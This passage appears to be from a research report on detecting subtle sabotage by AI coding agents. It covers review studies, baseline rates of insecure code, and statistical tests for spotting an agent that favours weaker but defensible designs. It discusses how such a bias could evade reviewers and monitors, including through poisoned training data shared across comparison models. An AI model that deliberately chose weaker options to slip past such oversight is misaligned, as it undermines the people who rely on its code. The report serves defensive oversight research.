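The likely reason is that a logic error contradicts something the auditor can look up. If a paper defines an average over all samples and the code divides by some other number, the auditor can find the error by comparing the two. But there is nothing to look up that would show a training set of 1,000 examples is too small. The auditor has to work out what would have happened with 10,000, either by running the experiment or by using good judgement about experiments. Some of the human auditors thought language models were weak at judging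 design decisions. A reviewer of the login service has the same difficulty with a failure counter kept in memory, which becomes a problem only if the company adds a second server.

Harmless oddities also distorted the auditors' confidence. Real research code is full of small, innocent bugs and strange choices, and an auditor has to decide which of them matter. Half of the codebases were honest, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors mostly put the probability of sabotage above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 usually stayed below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar problem in hardware review. The twelve language models it tested on code that describes computer chips failed mainly by rejecting correct code, and less by missing bugs.

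If auditors are all too suspicious to the same degree, the AUROC doesn't fall, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the human auditors differed in how suspicious they were, so one person's 60% could mean the same as another's 30%, and pooling their scores scrambled the order. An overseer who wants to use suspicion scores should therefore first run the same auditor on plenty of honest code to find out what scores honest code gets.

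### Screening every piece of work

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to showing how much of a bias survives when a company reviews everything its agents produce and throws out whatever fails. They gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a precisely defined quantity to estimate, and left the other decisions to them. One hypothesis was that soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Another was that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and a third concerned television news and political views.

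Four language models ran the analyses, each under five prompts that differed in their attitude to the hypothesis. The neutral prompt contained no opinion about it, the sceptical prompt described it as probably false, and the enthusiastic prompt treated it as true. Two confirmation-seeking prompts instructed the agent to look for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, one much more forcefully than the other. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the transcript of every run, including the code and its output, scored 13 aspects of the method and gave a verdict. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

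Even among the approved runs, the prompted attitude shifted the conclusions. The sceptical agents and the most forcefully prompted ones differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, in how often they declared the hypothesis supported. Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference, and most of the shift came from agents that searched for a favourable analysis. The auditor could approve many of the results because a careful analyst might have chosen the same method. A specification curve of many runs can show this shift, but a reviewer looking at one run has nothing to compare it with.

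Screening removed part of the bias. The auditor rejected 53% of the runs under the milder confirmation-seeking prompt and 57% under the stronger one, against 23% of neutral runs. Its written reasons show that the confirmation-seeking agents searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often than the others, and a reviewer can catch both problems in a single run.

These rates also show how much one verdict is worth. A rejection was 57/23 ≈ 2.5 times as probable under the strongest prompt as under the neutral one. An approval has a ratio of 43/77 ≈ 0.56, which is mild evidence of neutrality. But the figures vary enormously with the model that did the analysis:

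| Model doing the analysis | Neutral runs rejected | Runs rejected under the strongest prompt | Ratio for a rejection | Ratio for an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 2.9 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 1.1 | 0.96 |

A rejection was fairly strong evidence of a confirmation-seeking prompt when the run was by Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the auditor rarely rejected that model's neutral work, but it was almost no evidence when the run was by Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since the auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may have been more lenient toward work that resembled its own. An overseer can infer little from a rejection without knowing how often the same reviewer rejects the same model's honest work.

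The experiment probably overstates how well the auditor would detect real sabotage. The bias came from a prompt, and the auditor may have seen that prompt because it read the full conversation. Someone who reviews a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase, often sees only the change and its description.

### What human reviewers notice

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a controlled experiment on human security review, using code much like the login service. They asked 150 volunteers, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional development experience, to review a 160-line Java feature for registering users. The code had two flaws that a competent reviewer shouldn't accept. It hashed passwords with MD5, a fast function that security experts have long considered broken, and it logged the user's email address and plain-text password when a database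 query failed.

The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One got no special instructions, and a second was told that the review was about security. The other two also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items that fitted this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Noticed MD5 | Noticed the password in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
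| Focus on security | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| Security and general checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| Security and tailored checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

Asking for a security review greatly improved detection, and adding checklists brought no significant further improvement. Braz and colleagues say the request made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate for MD5 roughly tripled. Reviewers who had no instructions and missed MD5 mostly said that they lacked the knowledge or had been looking at other things. One expected "some separate security assessment".

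Nearly four in five developers approved code that used MD5 when nobody mentioned security. Their approval would be poor evidence that a change is free of overt flaws, and even poorer evidence about a defensible choice such as PBKDF2 with a respectable iteration count. The experiment can't show how often reviewers would have objected to sound code, because everyone reviewed the same flawed feature. Still, the easiest improvement is to tell reviewers what to look for.

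A reviewer may also notice two acceptable options and still not prefer the more secure one. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Both patches passed the tests, and the researchers checked by hand that each could fix the flaw, so each pair resembles a small set of reasonable options. Of the 93 participants whose answers counted, most were master's students and 14 were professionals. Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36%. The professionals mentioned security in 27% and ease of understanding in 43%, perhaps because they assumed that both patches worked.

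After each choice, the researchers told the participant that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, although language models had written both. Participants switched to the other patch 17% of the time when told that a model had written their pick, but only 6% of the time when told that a person had. The 14 professionals switched 7% of the time in both cases, but the group is too small to settle whether experience removes the effect. A reviewer's preference partly reflects how readable the code is and who supposedly wrote it, so a count of reviewers' choices is not a security score.

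### What language-model reviewers notice

Companies increasingly give the first review to another model, and these reviewers have quickly become better at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the change was merged, and others were found afterwards. The researchers gave each pull request to a review agent without telling it that there was a bug, and asked it to list its findings in order of severity. A panel of three models then decided whether any finding described the known bug.

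The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, had the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the auditors in Auditing Sabotage Bench and only about five months older, did so in 47.7%. Together, the best agent and the human reviewers would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines. The earlier *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead measured the share of human reviewers' issues that automated tools also raised, which was about 40%.

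When the agents failed, they had usually opened the right file. Across the six frontier models that Yang and colleagues analysed, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug and 80.2% commented on it, but only 56.2% diagnosed it correctly. In one case, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said what the code was supposed to do, and the models believed them. A reviewer that accepts a false description of what code does is unlikely to question a plausible reason for choosing PBKDF2.

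The 71.9% recall also doesn't apply to choices between defensible designs, because the benchmark leaves most of them out. Yang and colleagues wanted confirmed bugs, so they removed comments about style and refactoring, along with concerns that the discussion had resolved or the developers had declined. This filter would discard exchanges such as a remark that Argon2 would be stronger, followed by a reply about FIPS. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't provide a likelihood ratio, which requires the rate of findings on sound code as well as on faulty code.

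Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, did include sound code. Their tool PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, blocked 49 of 63 pull requests that contained a vulnerability and 4 of 50 in which the vulnerability had been completely fixed. It was thus nearly ten times as likely to block a vulnerable change as a repaired one. This ratio is far better than 1.375 and shows how useful a single review can be when the code has a definite flaw. But it does not measure how well a review separates saboteurs from honest agents, who also write vulnerable code. Chen and colleagues accept that a reviewer cannot infer the author's intent.

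A reviewer can block a vulnerable change for the wrong reason. On 31 vulnerable pull requests from one benchmark, CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 but named the actual vulnerability in only 16. Most of the gap came from 14 cases where the code lacked a necessary check, such as whether a user owns the record they request. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of these and named the missing check in 3. PRGuard also blocked 9 and named the missing check in all 9, although its makers also built the benchmark. If the log records only that a reviewer blocked the change, an overseer could mistake a trivial objection for evidence about the agent's security choices.

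Giving human reviewers a model's output doesn't necessarily fix this. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. Developers who had the reviews found more low-severity issues than those without them, but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

### What each review should record

Even when a company looks for sabotage by counting choices across many changes, reviewers still need to catch overt flaws, which no company should leave in place while it gathers statistics. They also need to record what happened at each decision, because later analysts can't easily reconstruct it from the code. Bertran and colleagues extracted the decisions from every run with a codebook, a fixed list of questions for each dataset, such as how the agent had transformed the outcome and which other variables it had controlled for. They could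 then trace differences in the results to particular choices.

Using a codebook for the login service, a reviewer could record which hashing method the agent used and with what settings, where it kept the failure counts, and how long a login lasted. For each decision, the reviewer would also note the available alternatives, the agent's stated reason, and any facts that affect how the options rank, such as how many copies of the service the deployment files specified at the time. If the agent makes a claim about FIPS customers, the reviewer can check it that day by asking someone, but a year later nobody may remember.

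Ordinary review comments are a poor substitute for a log of the agent's design decisions, because people mostly comment when they object. From the objections alone, a reader might learn that an agent used a weaker design 55 times, but not whether it had 60 opportunities or 600. The log also has to include the decisions where the agent picked the strongest option and nobody commented.

It also has to keep the agent's first submission, from before the reviewer asked for changes. Suppose reviewers persuade every agent to reverse half of its weaker choices. The merged code then contains weaker choices in 27.5% of the suspect's decisions and 20% of the honest agents', so the suspect's excess shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. An overseer who compared the suspect's merged code with unreviewed code from honest agents would see 27.5% against 40%, and might conclude that the suspect was unusually careful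 about security.

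## How often coding assistants choose weaker code without any sabotage

Since 2021, researchers have measured how often AI assistants write insecure code, with results ranging from about 12% to 82%. These figures can't simply replace the hypothetical 40% baseline in the login example, because the studies count outright vulnerabilities and each counts them differently. The studies are more useful for learning what makes an honest agent's code better or worse, which an overseer has to know before calling any agent's rate excessive.

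### Early studies

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, on programming tasks where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of its completions were vulnerable, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

*SoK*, a review of the field by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), concludes from early evidence that coding assistants can lead developers to write less secure programs. But the first experiments disagreed about the size of the effect. Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues at New York University had students write a small C program, and found that an assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs by no more than 10%. The different tasks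 may explain the disagreement. Both experiments used models that are many generations old, and in both a person decided which suggestions to keep.

### Working code that is usually vulnerable

Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, LSCBench, tests agents that make those decisions themselves. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from a public catalogue and 35 from security experts who adapted flaws in their companies' software. For each one, the researchers removed the code that had contained the flaw, along with varying amounts of surrounding code. The agent has to rewrite a function, one or more whole files, or up to about 8,000 lines of the project, for a total of 450 tasks.

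The specification describes what the missing code should do without mentioning security. The agent works without internet access, and when it stops, hidden tests check whether the code works and then attack the running program. To check the tests, the researchers pasted the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped any task where the result still passed the security test.

| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Share of working code that is vulnerable |
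|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

The last column, which counts only working code, is the closest to a baseline rate. The column before it mixes security with competence, because a program that doesn't run counts as a failure even if it was written with security in mind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks clearly worse than GLM-5.3 in that column, but the two do equally well in the last one.

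These rates are far higher than an agent's rate in everyday work would be. Each task comes from a place where a developer has already made a security mistake, and the researchers selected the hardest of the catalogued vulnerabilities in each language. The rates also vary widely by kind of decision. About 56% of the working solutions were vulnerable when the original flaw involved memory safety, such as reading past the end of a list, compared with about 99% when the original flaw revealed information the program should have withheld.

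Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a bounds check is part of writing a loop well, so a good programmer includes it without being asked. Which data a page may reveal is a policy, and the specification doesn't include it. An agent that mostly writes web pages will therefore have a higher rate of vulnerable code than one that mostly writes low-level C, even if both are equally honest and skilled.

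### Why the published rates disagree

Other agent benchmarks also report low rates of secure code. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) puts agents in the situations where human developers introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a best result of 23.8% correct and secure code on C and C++ tasks, and 11.8% for an older agent on real-world feature requests.

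Studies of ordinary code find far fewer problems. Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 files credited to AI tools in public GitHub repositories and, according to Surikov's *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Surikov also ran an experiment in which four Claude models wrote Python programs from 26 short prompts.

| Measurement | What it counts | How it finds flaws | Share with a flaw |
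|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in 2021 | Completions in risky situations | Static analysis and manual inspection | About 40% |
| LSCBench | Working solutions at the sites of known flaws | Attacks on the running program | 72–82% |
| Surikov | Python programs from 26 prompts | Two static analysers | 46–69% |
| Guo and colleagues | Working solutions to short Python tasks | Security tests | 18–20% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | AI-credited files on GitHub | Automatic detection | 12.1% |

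Much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. A public repository contains many files that an attacker could not exploit, while LSCBench contains none. Task size also matters, because a longer program has more places to go wrong. Guo and colleagues' tasks come from a benchmark whose solutions average about eight lines, whereas even the smallest LSCBench tasks remove an average of 155 lines.

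The reported rate of flaws in the same code can depend on whether a study counts files or individual decisions. Suppose each file involves ten independent security decisions, and an agent gets each one wrong 1.3% of the time. A study that counts decisions would report a rate of 1.3%, while one that counts files with at least one flaw would report about 12%.

The results also depend on how the code is scored. Patir and colleagues point out that a static analyser's coverage depends on the language, the framework and its rules, so it can miss a flaw that a real attack would expose. An attack test gives convincing evidence of the flaw it targets, but it usually doesn't check the rest of the program.

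A baseline therefore has to use the same tasks and scorer as the suspect's choices. An overseer who took 12.1% as the honest rate and then gave Claude Fable 5 the LSCBench tasks would calculate an excess of about 60 percentage points, even though the model had done nothing unusual.

### Vulnerabilities are a poor substitute for weaker options

The main gap in this research is that it hardly measures the choices a subtle saboteur would exploit, since defensible designs pass tests for outright flaws. An agent could take the weaker option in every decision about the login service and still get a perfect score for security. A high rate of vulnerable code also doesn't show that an agent favours weaker designs when several are acceptable, because the agent may just be bad at noticing attacks.

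Some LSCBench tasks come down to a single free choice. In one, the agent had to write code that connects a storage device by running a system command. Four models passed the command's arguments as a list, which is safe. The other two put them in a string for the system shell to interpret, so an attacker could add commands. The specification allowed both approaches, and both worked. But a security reviewer who noticed the string would presumably reject it, so this is still a choice between a good design and a bad one.

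*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) comes closer to the login example. Ong and Vikati had Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents build the same web application, with features such as logins, file uploads and admin controls, without specifying the security defaults. They ran 33 attacks on the finished code. They attribute most of the difference in the headline scores to the web framework, so a baseline should keep the framework fixed. The experiment can't supply a rate for weaker but acceptable designs, because it had only 12 sessions and its tests were pass-or-fail.

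Honest models often pick a poorer option when several would work, at least on measures other than security. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all now old, to start projects where speed matters, such as a trading platform. Python is slow and usually a poor fit for such work, but the models used it in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a fast language designed for memory safety. Their recommendations also did not reliably match what they used. An agent that calls Argon2 the best choice and then writes PBKDF2 could be showing the same inconsistency without intending sabotage.

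To get a baseline for the login service, an overseer would have to have comparison agents make the same design decisions that the service required. The vulnerability studies can still help the overseer design that experiment, because they show which conditions have to stay the same.

### Instructions and corrections

Wu and colleagues repeated LSCBench with one sentence added to the prompt, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1 points. For three of the four models, the added sentence had a bigger effect than the 15-point bias in the running example. If the suspect's instructions include a security reminder and the comparison agents' don't, the reminder could hide a real bias.

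A reminder doesn't always help this much. When Guo and colleagues added one to short Python tasks, the rate of vulnerable code went from 27.5% to 25.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Advice written for the particular kind of code lowered the rate to 16.7%. Because the effect varies, an overseer can't correct for differences between agents' instructions by subtracting a standard amount, and needs to give every agent the same instructions.

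Guo and colleagues also showed three agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed the problem 85.7% of the time. In a new session, on another task with the same type of weakness, the agents wrote vulnerable code in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never received the correction.

These agents apparently repeated mistakes because they lost the reviewer's correction when the session ended, not out of bad faith. None of them saved it for later on its own initiative. An agent asked to use Argon2 on Monday might therefore write PBKDF2 again on Thursday without deliberately ignoring the request.

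A repeat within one session is less common. When the correction was still in the conversation, the rate on a variant of the same task was 13.9%, compared with 36.7% for agents without the correction. An overseer should therefore record whether the agent still had access to the earlier review. All three agents in this experiment ran on Qwen3.6, so the effect of a correction may be larger or smaller with other models.

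### Weaknesses copied from the surrounding code

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working, secure code in 20.0% of LSCBench tasks when it filled in functions, and in 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent with more freedom designs its own checks, while one filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, including its flaw.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of existing code directly by giving agents identical tasks in copies of a repository that differed only in how secure the related code was.

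One experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and had the agent rewrite it from a short description. Code elsewhere in the project did a similar job, but it included the necessary safety check in only one of the two copies of the project. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to crash the flawed version.

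All five models succeeded less often when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most affected, succeeded in 91% of runs with the secure code and 42% with the insecure code.

In the other experiment's 96 tasks, agents built a new web application alongside finished, unrelated ones. Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Kinds of flaws that couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference. The agents seem to copy specific patterns rather than become careless in general after seeing careless code.

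The 35-point gap is probably near the upper end of what happens in practice, because Sun and colleagues selected C and C++ tasks that had a close match elsewhere in the project, and agents had to read the surrounding code to complete them. Still, an overseer who measured GPT-5.6 Sol in a clean repository would see it fail in 9% of runs, then in 58% in an old, insecure repository, an apparent excess of 49 points.

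Ordinary instructions can widen this gap. When the researchers asked agents to follow the repository's structure and style, as many companies do, all five models became more sensitive to insecure examples in the C and C++ tasks. Telling them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the web tasks, that warning also made secure neighbouring code less helpful to the agents, so it seems to have made them rely less on existing code of any quality.

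When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code just after writing it, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. An explanation given after the fact isn't always the real cause, but the experiment supports this one because the two copies differed only in the example.

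The agents rarely mentioned the problem without being prompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases, and three of the five models never did. These results suggest that an agent that can recognise a weakness, writes it anyway and doesn't mention it could just as well be an honest agent following the project's conventions as a saboteur.

### When a new model changes the baseline

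Model updates can also change the honest rate. Amplifying has given five Claude models the same open-ended requests, such as "add caching", in the same four starter projects. It recorded whether each model used an existing tool or wrote the feature itself (Amplifying calls this "custom code").

| Model | Newest training data | Custom code, all categories | Hand-written caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
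| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

The overall rise is fairly convincing because the two newest models are within a percentage point of each other. The figures for single categories are less certain. Fable 5's 57%, for example, comes from 16 of 28 answers, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 39% to 73%. Some categories barely changed. Custom email code made up 32% of Sonnet 4.5's picks and 34% of Fable 5's, with lower figures in between.

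Picks are also identified imperfectly, because Claude Code does this by reading its own answers. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 answers labelled as custom code in the first edition, about 80% were labelled correctly. Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells benchmarking to companies that make developer tools, and those companies have more reason to buy it if they believe coding agents are replacing their products. This is a reason to check the trend before relying on it, though it doesn't explain why the newer models would score higher on the same prompts.

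Suppose an overseer counts every hand-written cache as the weaker option and measured a baseline rate of 33% with Opus 4.6. The company then switches to Fable 5, and the overseer tests it on 20 caching decisions. To keep the false positive rate below 5% at that baseline, the overseer raises an alarm at 11 or more hand-written caches. If Fable 5 hand-writes 57% of its caches without any sabotage, it will set off the alarm about two times in three.

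The change may well be harmless. In one of Amplifying's examples, Fable 5's stated reason for favoring an in-memory cache was that the project ran as a single process and had no Redis. An in-memory cache isn't necessarily the weaker option in that setting. The overseer would have detected a new model generation's preference for writing small components itself and labeled it "weaker".

Surikov's results show that the rate of security findings can change in the same way. Static analysers reported security findings in 53% of Sonnet 4.6's first drafts and 65% of the newer Sonnet 5's. An overseer who still used Sonnet 4.6's rate as the baseline would see an excess of 12 points. An outdated or mismatched baseline can also hide a bias. Opus 4.8 had findings in 46% of its drafts and the small model Haiku 4.5 in 69%. A 15-point bias would raise Opus 4.8's rate to about 61%, which would still be lower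 than Haiku's.

The baseline thus needs a new measurement whenever the suspect's model changes, and the comparison agents should be of similar age and ability.

### Comparison agents that share the bias

The closest match for a suspect model is another model from the same company. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed on whether to build or use a tool for 95% of the 248 requests that Amplifying compared. Using one as the baseline for the other would avoid most of the drift, but models from the same company are also the most likely to share a bias. If someone tampered with training data that both models learned from, both could choose the same weaker options, and the comparison would show no excess.

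Partial contamination makes a bias harder to detect. Let $h$ be the honest rate, $b$ the suspect's bias, and $f$ the fraction of comparison agents that have the same bias. The measured excess is

$$(h+b)-(h+fb)=(1-f)\,b.$$

If half of the comparison agents share the 15-point bias, the measured excess is 7.5 points. The test then needs about 380 decisions instead of 93 to keep the same false positive rate and power. If all of them share the bias, the test can't detect it with any number of decisions.

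Models from several companies are less likely to share a planted bias, but they share many tendencies. Twist and colleagues found that all eight models they studied chose the same three Python libraries most often. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) found that two Chinese models mostly agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on developer tools when asked in English. The answers changed when the same questions were asked in Chinese, so the language of the request should also be held constant.

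*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compared nine scripts from three assistants and found that 9 of 17 vulnerability types appeared in code from all three. This is weak evidence, partly because an AI model reviewed the scripts. The model could also report at most five problems per script and reported exactly five every time, which would make the assistants look alike even if one were much worse.

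LSCBench better shows how much the models' failures overlap. None of the six models produced code that was both working and secure for 252 of the 450 tasks, all six did for 19, and exactly one did for 62. Some of the shared failures have an innocent explanation, since two models that learned from the same public code can make the same mistake without anyone having planted it. Wu and colleagues' experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability.

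If all honest agents share a habit of choosing weaker code, the baseline should include it, because the suspected agent would have it too. However, the counts look the same whether the shared habit is innocent or planted. Human developers could provide an independent check, but existing agent benchmarks can't be used to measure how often humans choose weaker code. Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities include only tasks where a human made the mistake, so the original developers failed all of them.

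An overseer using a mixed panel must also decide which member to compare the suspect with. Kimi-K3's working code on LSCBench was vulnerable about 10 percentage points more often than Claude Fable 5's. With about 410 working solutions from each, the difference is probably not due to chance. But the experts who read 20 of Kimi-K3's failed attempts found an ordinary explanation, which was that it treated the specification as complete and left out anything not mentioned there. An overseer should report the range of rates across the panel as well as the average, and be slow to accuse an agent whose rate falls inside that range.

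The suspect's own code can also contaminate the baseline. After six months of work on a repository, the suspect may have filled it with weaker designs. Comparison agents given the current version may copy those designs, as Sun and colleagues' agents did, and their rate of choosing weaker options would then rise toward the suspect's. To check for this, the overseer can run the comparison agents on both the current version and a copy from before the suspect's first change. If they choose the weaker option much more often on the current version, the suspect's earlier code is probably influencing them, and the older copy gives the cleaner baseline.

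## Testing whether an agent favours the weaker option

Suppose an overseer has measured a baseline rate of 40% for choosing the weaker option, and the suspect chose it in 110 of 200 scored decisions. An honest agent would choose it 80 times on average, but its count would vary between batches. The overseer needs to know whether this variation could produce 110.

If the decisions are independent and an honest agent takes the weaker option with probability $p_0$ each time, the number of weaker choices in $n$ decisions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a weighted coin. The mean is $np_0$. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from the mean, is

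$$\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}=\sqrt{200\times0.4\times0.6}\approx 6.9.$$

The suspect's count of 110 is 30 above the mean, or about 4.3 standard deviations. If the agent is honest, the exact binomial probability of 110 or more out of 200, known as the p-value, is about 1 in 77,000.

Suppose an agent takes the weaker option in 110 of 200 choices, and an honest agent would take it 40% of the time. The p-value is the probability that an honest agent would take the weaker option at least 110 times. The probability that this agent is honest also depends on how suspicious the overseer was beforehand. The likelihood ratio comparing an agent that takes the weaker option 55% of the time with an honest one is about 9,300, enough to raise a 1% suspicion to about 99%. Both the p-value and the likelihood ratio depend on the 40% baseline. If the baseline were really 50%, a count of 110 would be only 1.4 standard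 deviations above the mean.

### A precedent from a Texas grand jury

Courts have accepted this kind of calculation as evidence since the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) involved Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American man indicted by a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas. He argued that the commissioners who chose people to summon for grand jury service, largely at their own discretion, discriminated against Mexican-Americans.

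Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the population, so a random draw would have included about 688 of them, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number was 339, which is 29 standard deviations too low. The Court put the probability of such a large shortfall occurring by chance at less than 1 in $10^{140}$. It also said that, as a rule of thumb for large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes the hypothesis of a random draw suspect.

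The disparity alone did not settle the case. Partida had to show that he belonged to an identifiable group and that the county had substantially underrepresented it over a significant period. The commissioners' wide discretion, which made abuse easy, supported his case. Together these made a prima facie case, one that succeeds unless the other side answers it, so the State then had to explain the disparity. Its only witness was the judge who had appointed the commissioners, and it never called the commissioners themselves. Partida won by five votes to four. The majority stressed that a similar disparity might have an explanation in another case, but that the State hadn't supplied one in this case.

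An overseer could likewise treat an excess of 4.3 standard deviations as grounds for demanding an explanation from whoever runs the agent. The explanation should be one the overseer can check, such as an instruction to avoid adding new services. An agent's bare denial is surely worth no more than a commissioner's, which the Court noted would not have been enough.

The State's lawyer also challenged the baseline at oral argument, suggesting that differences in education explained the gap. Counting only adults over 25 with some schooling would have lowered the Mexican-American share from 79% to 65%, but the odds of so few being summoned by chance would still have been below 1 in $10^{50}$. With a disparity that large, a moderate error in the baseline hardly matters. Coding agents are unlikely to show so large a disparity, so errors in the baseline matter more when testing them.

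In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a later case nearer the borderline, Judge Widener rejected a claim that a South Carolina county had underrepresented black people on its grand juries. The defendant had compared the juries with the county's population, which was 47% black. But the county drew jurors from its voting rolls, which were 38% black, and Widener used that figure. On that basis, the shortfall over seven years was 2.9 standard deviations. With the defendant's baseline, the same formula gives about 4.9.

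The appeals court decided that even 2.9 wasn't enough, partly because the gap shrank to 2.0 without the data for 1971. This part of the reasoning is weaker, because 1971 had by far the largest shortfall of the seven years, and removing the worst year shrinks almost any disparity. There may have been a good reason to exclude that year, but the period should have been chosen before anyone saw the counts.

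### How many decisions a test needs

An overseer who is planning a test has to choose a false positive rate, a power and the smallest excess worth detecting. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of decisions needed when the baseline is known:

$$n=\left(\frac{z_0s_0+z_1s_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

Here $p_1$ is the biased agent's rate. The standard deviation of a single choice is $s_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ for an honest agent, and $s_1$ is the same expression with $p_1$ for a biased one. The two $z$ values come from the bell curve, $z_0$ from the chosen false positive rate and $z_1$ from the chosen power. For a false positive rate of 1%, the alarm threshold has to be 2.326 standard deviations above the honest mean. For 90% power, the biased agent's mean has to be another 1.282 of its own standard deviations above that threshold. Putting in 40% and 55% gives

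$$\left(\frac{2.326\times0.490+1.282\times0.497}{0.15}\right)^2\approx 140.4,$$

which rounds up to 141 decisions. This is more than the 93 mentioned earlier because that figure allowed a false positive rate of 5%. An excess of 5 points needs about 1,264 decisions, nine times as many for a third of the bias. NIST also gives a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, which adds about 7 decisions to the first figure and 20 to the second.

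These figures assume that the overseer knows the honest rate exactly. If the overseer has to estimate it from comparison agents, the test must allow for chance in both rates. The last column below uses the formula for comparing two proportions from *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, with the one-sided $z$ value of 2.326 in place of the two-sided value.

| True excess over a 40% baseline | Decisions needed, baseline known | Decisions needed from each side, baseline estimated |
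|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 79 | 161 |
| 15 points | 141 | 287 |
| 10 points | 317 | 643 |
| 5 points | 1,264 | 2,543 |

The two samples don't have to be the same size. The suspect's decisions may come from real work and be hard to collect, while an overseer can run comparison agents as often as the budget allows. With four comparison decisions for each of the suspect's, detecting a 15-point excess takes about 178 decisions from the suspect and 712 from the comparison agents.

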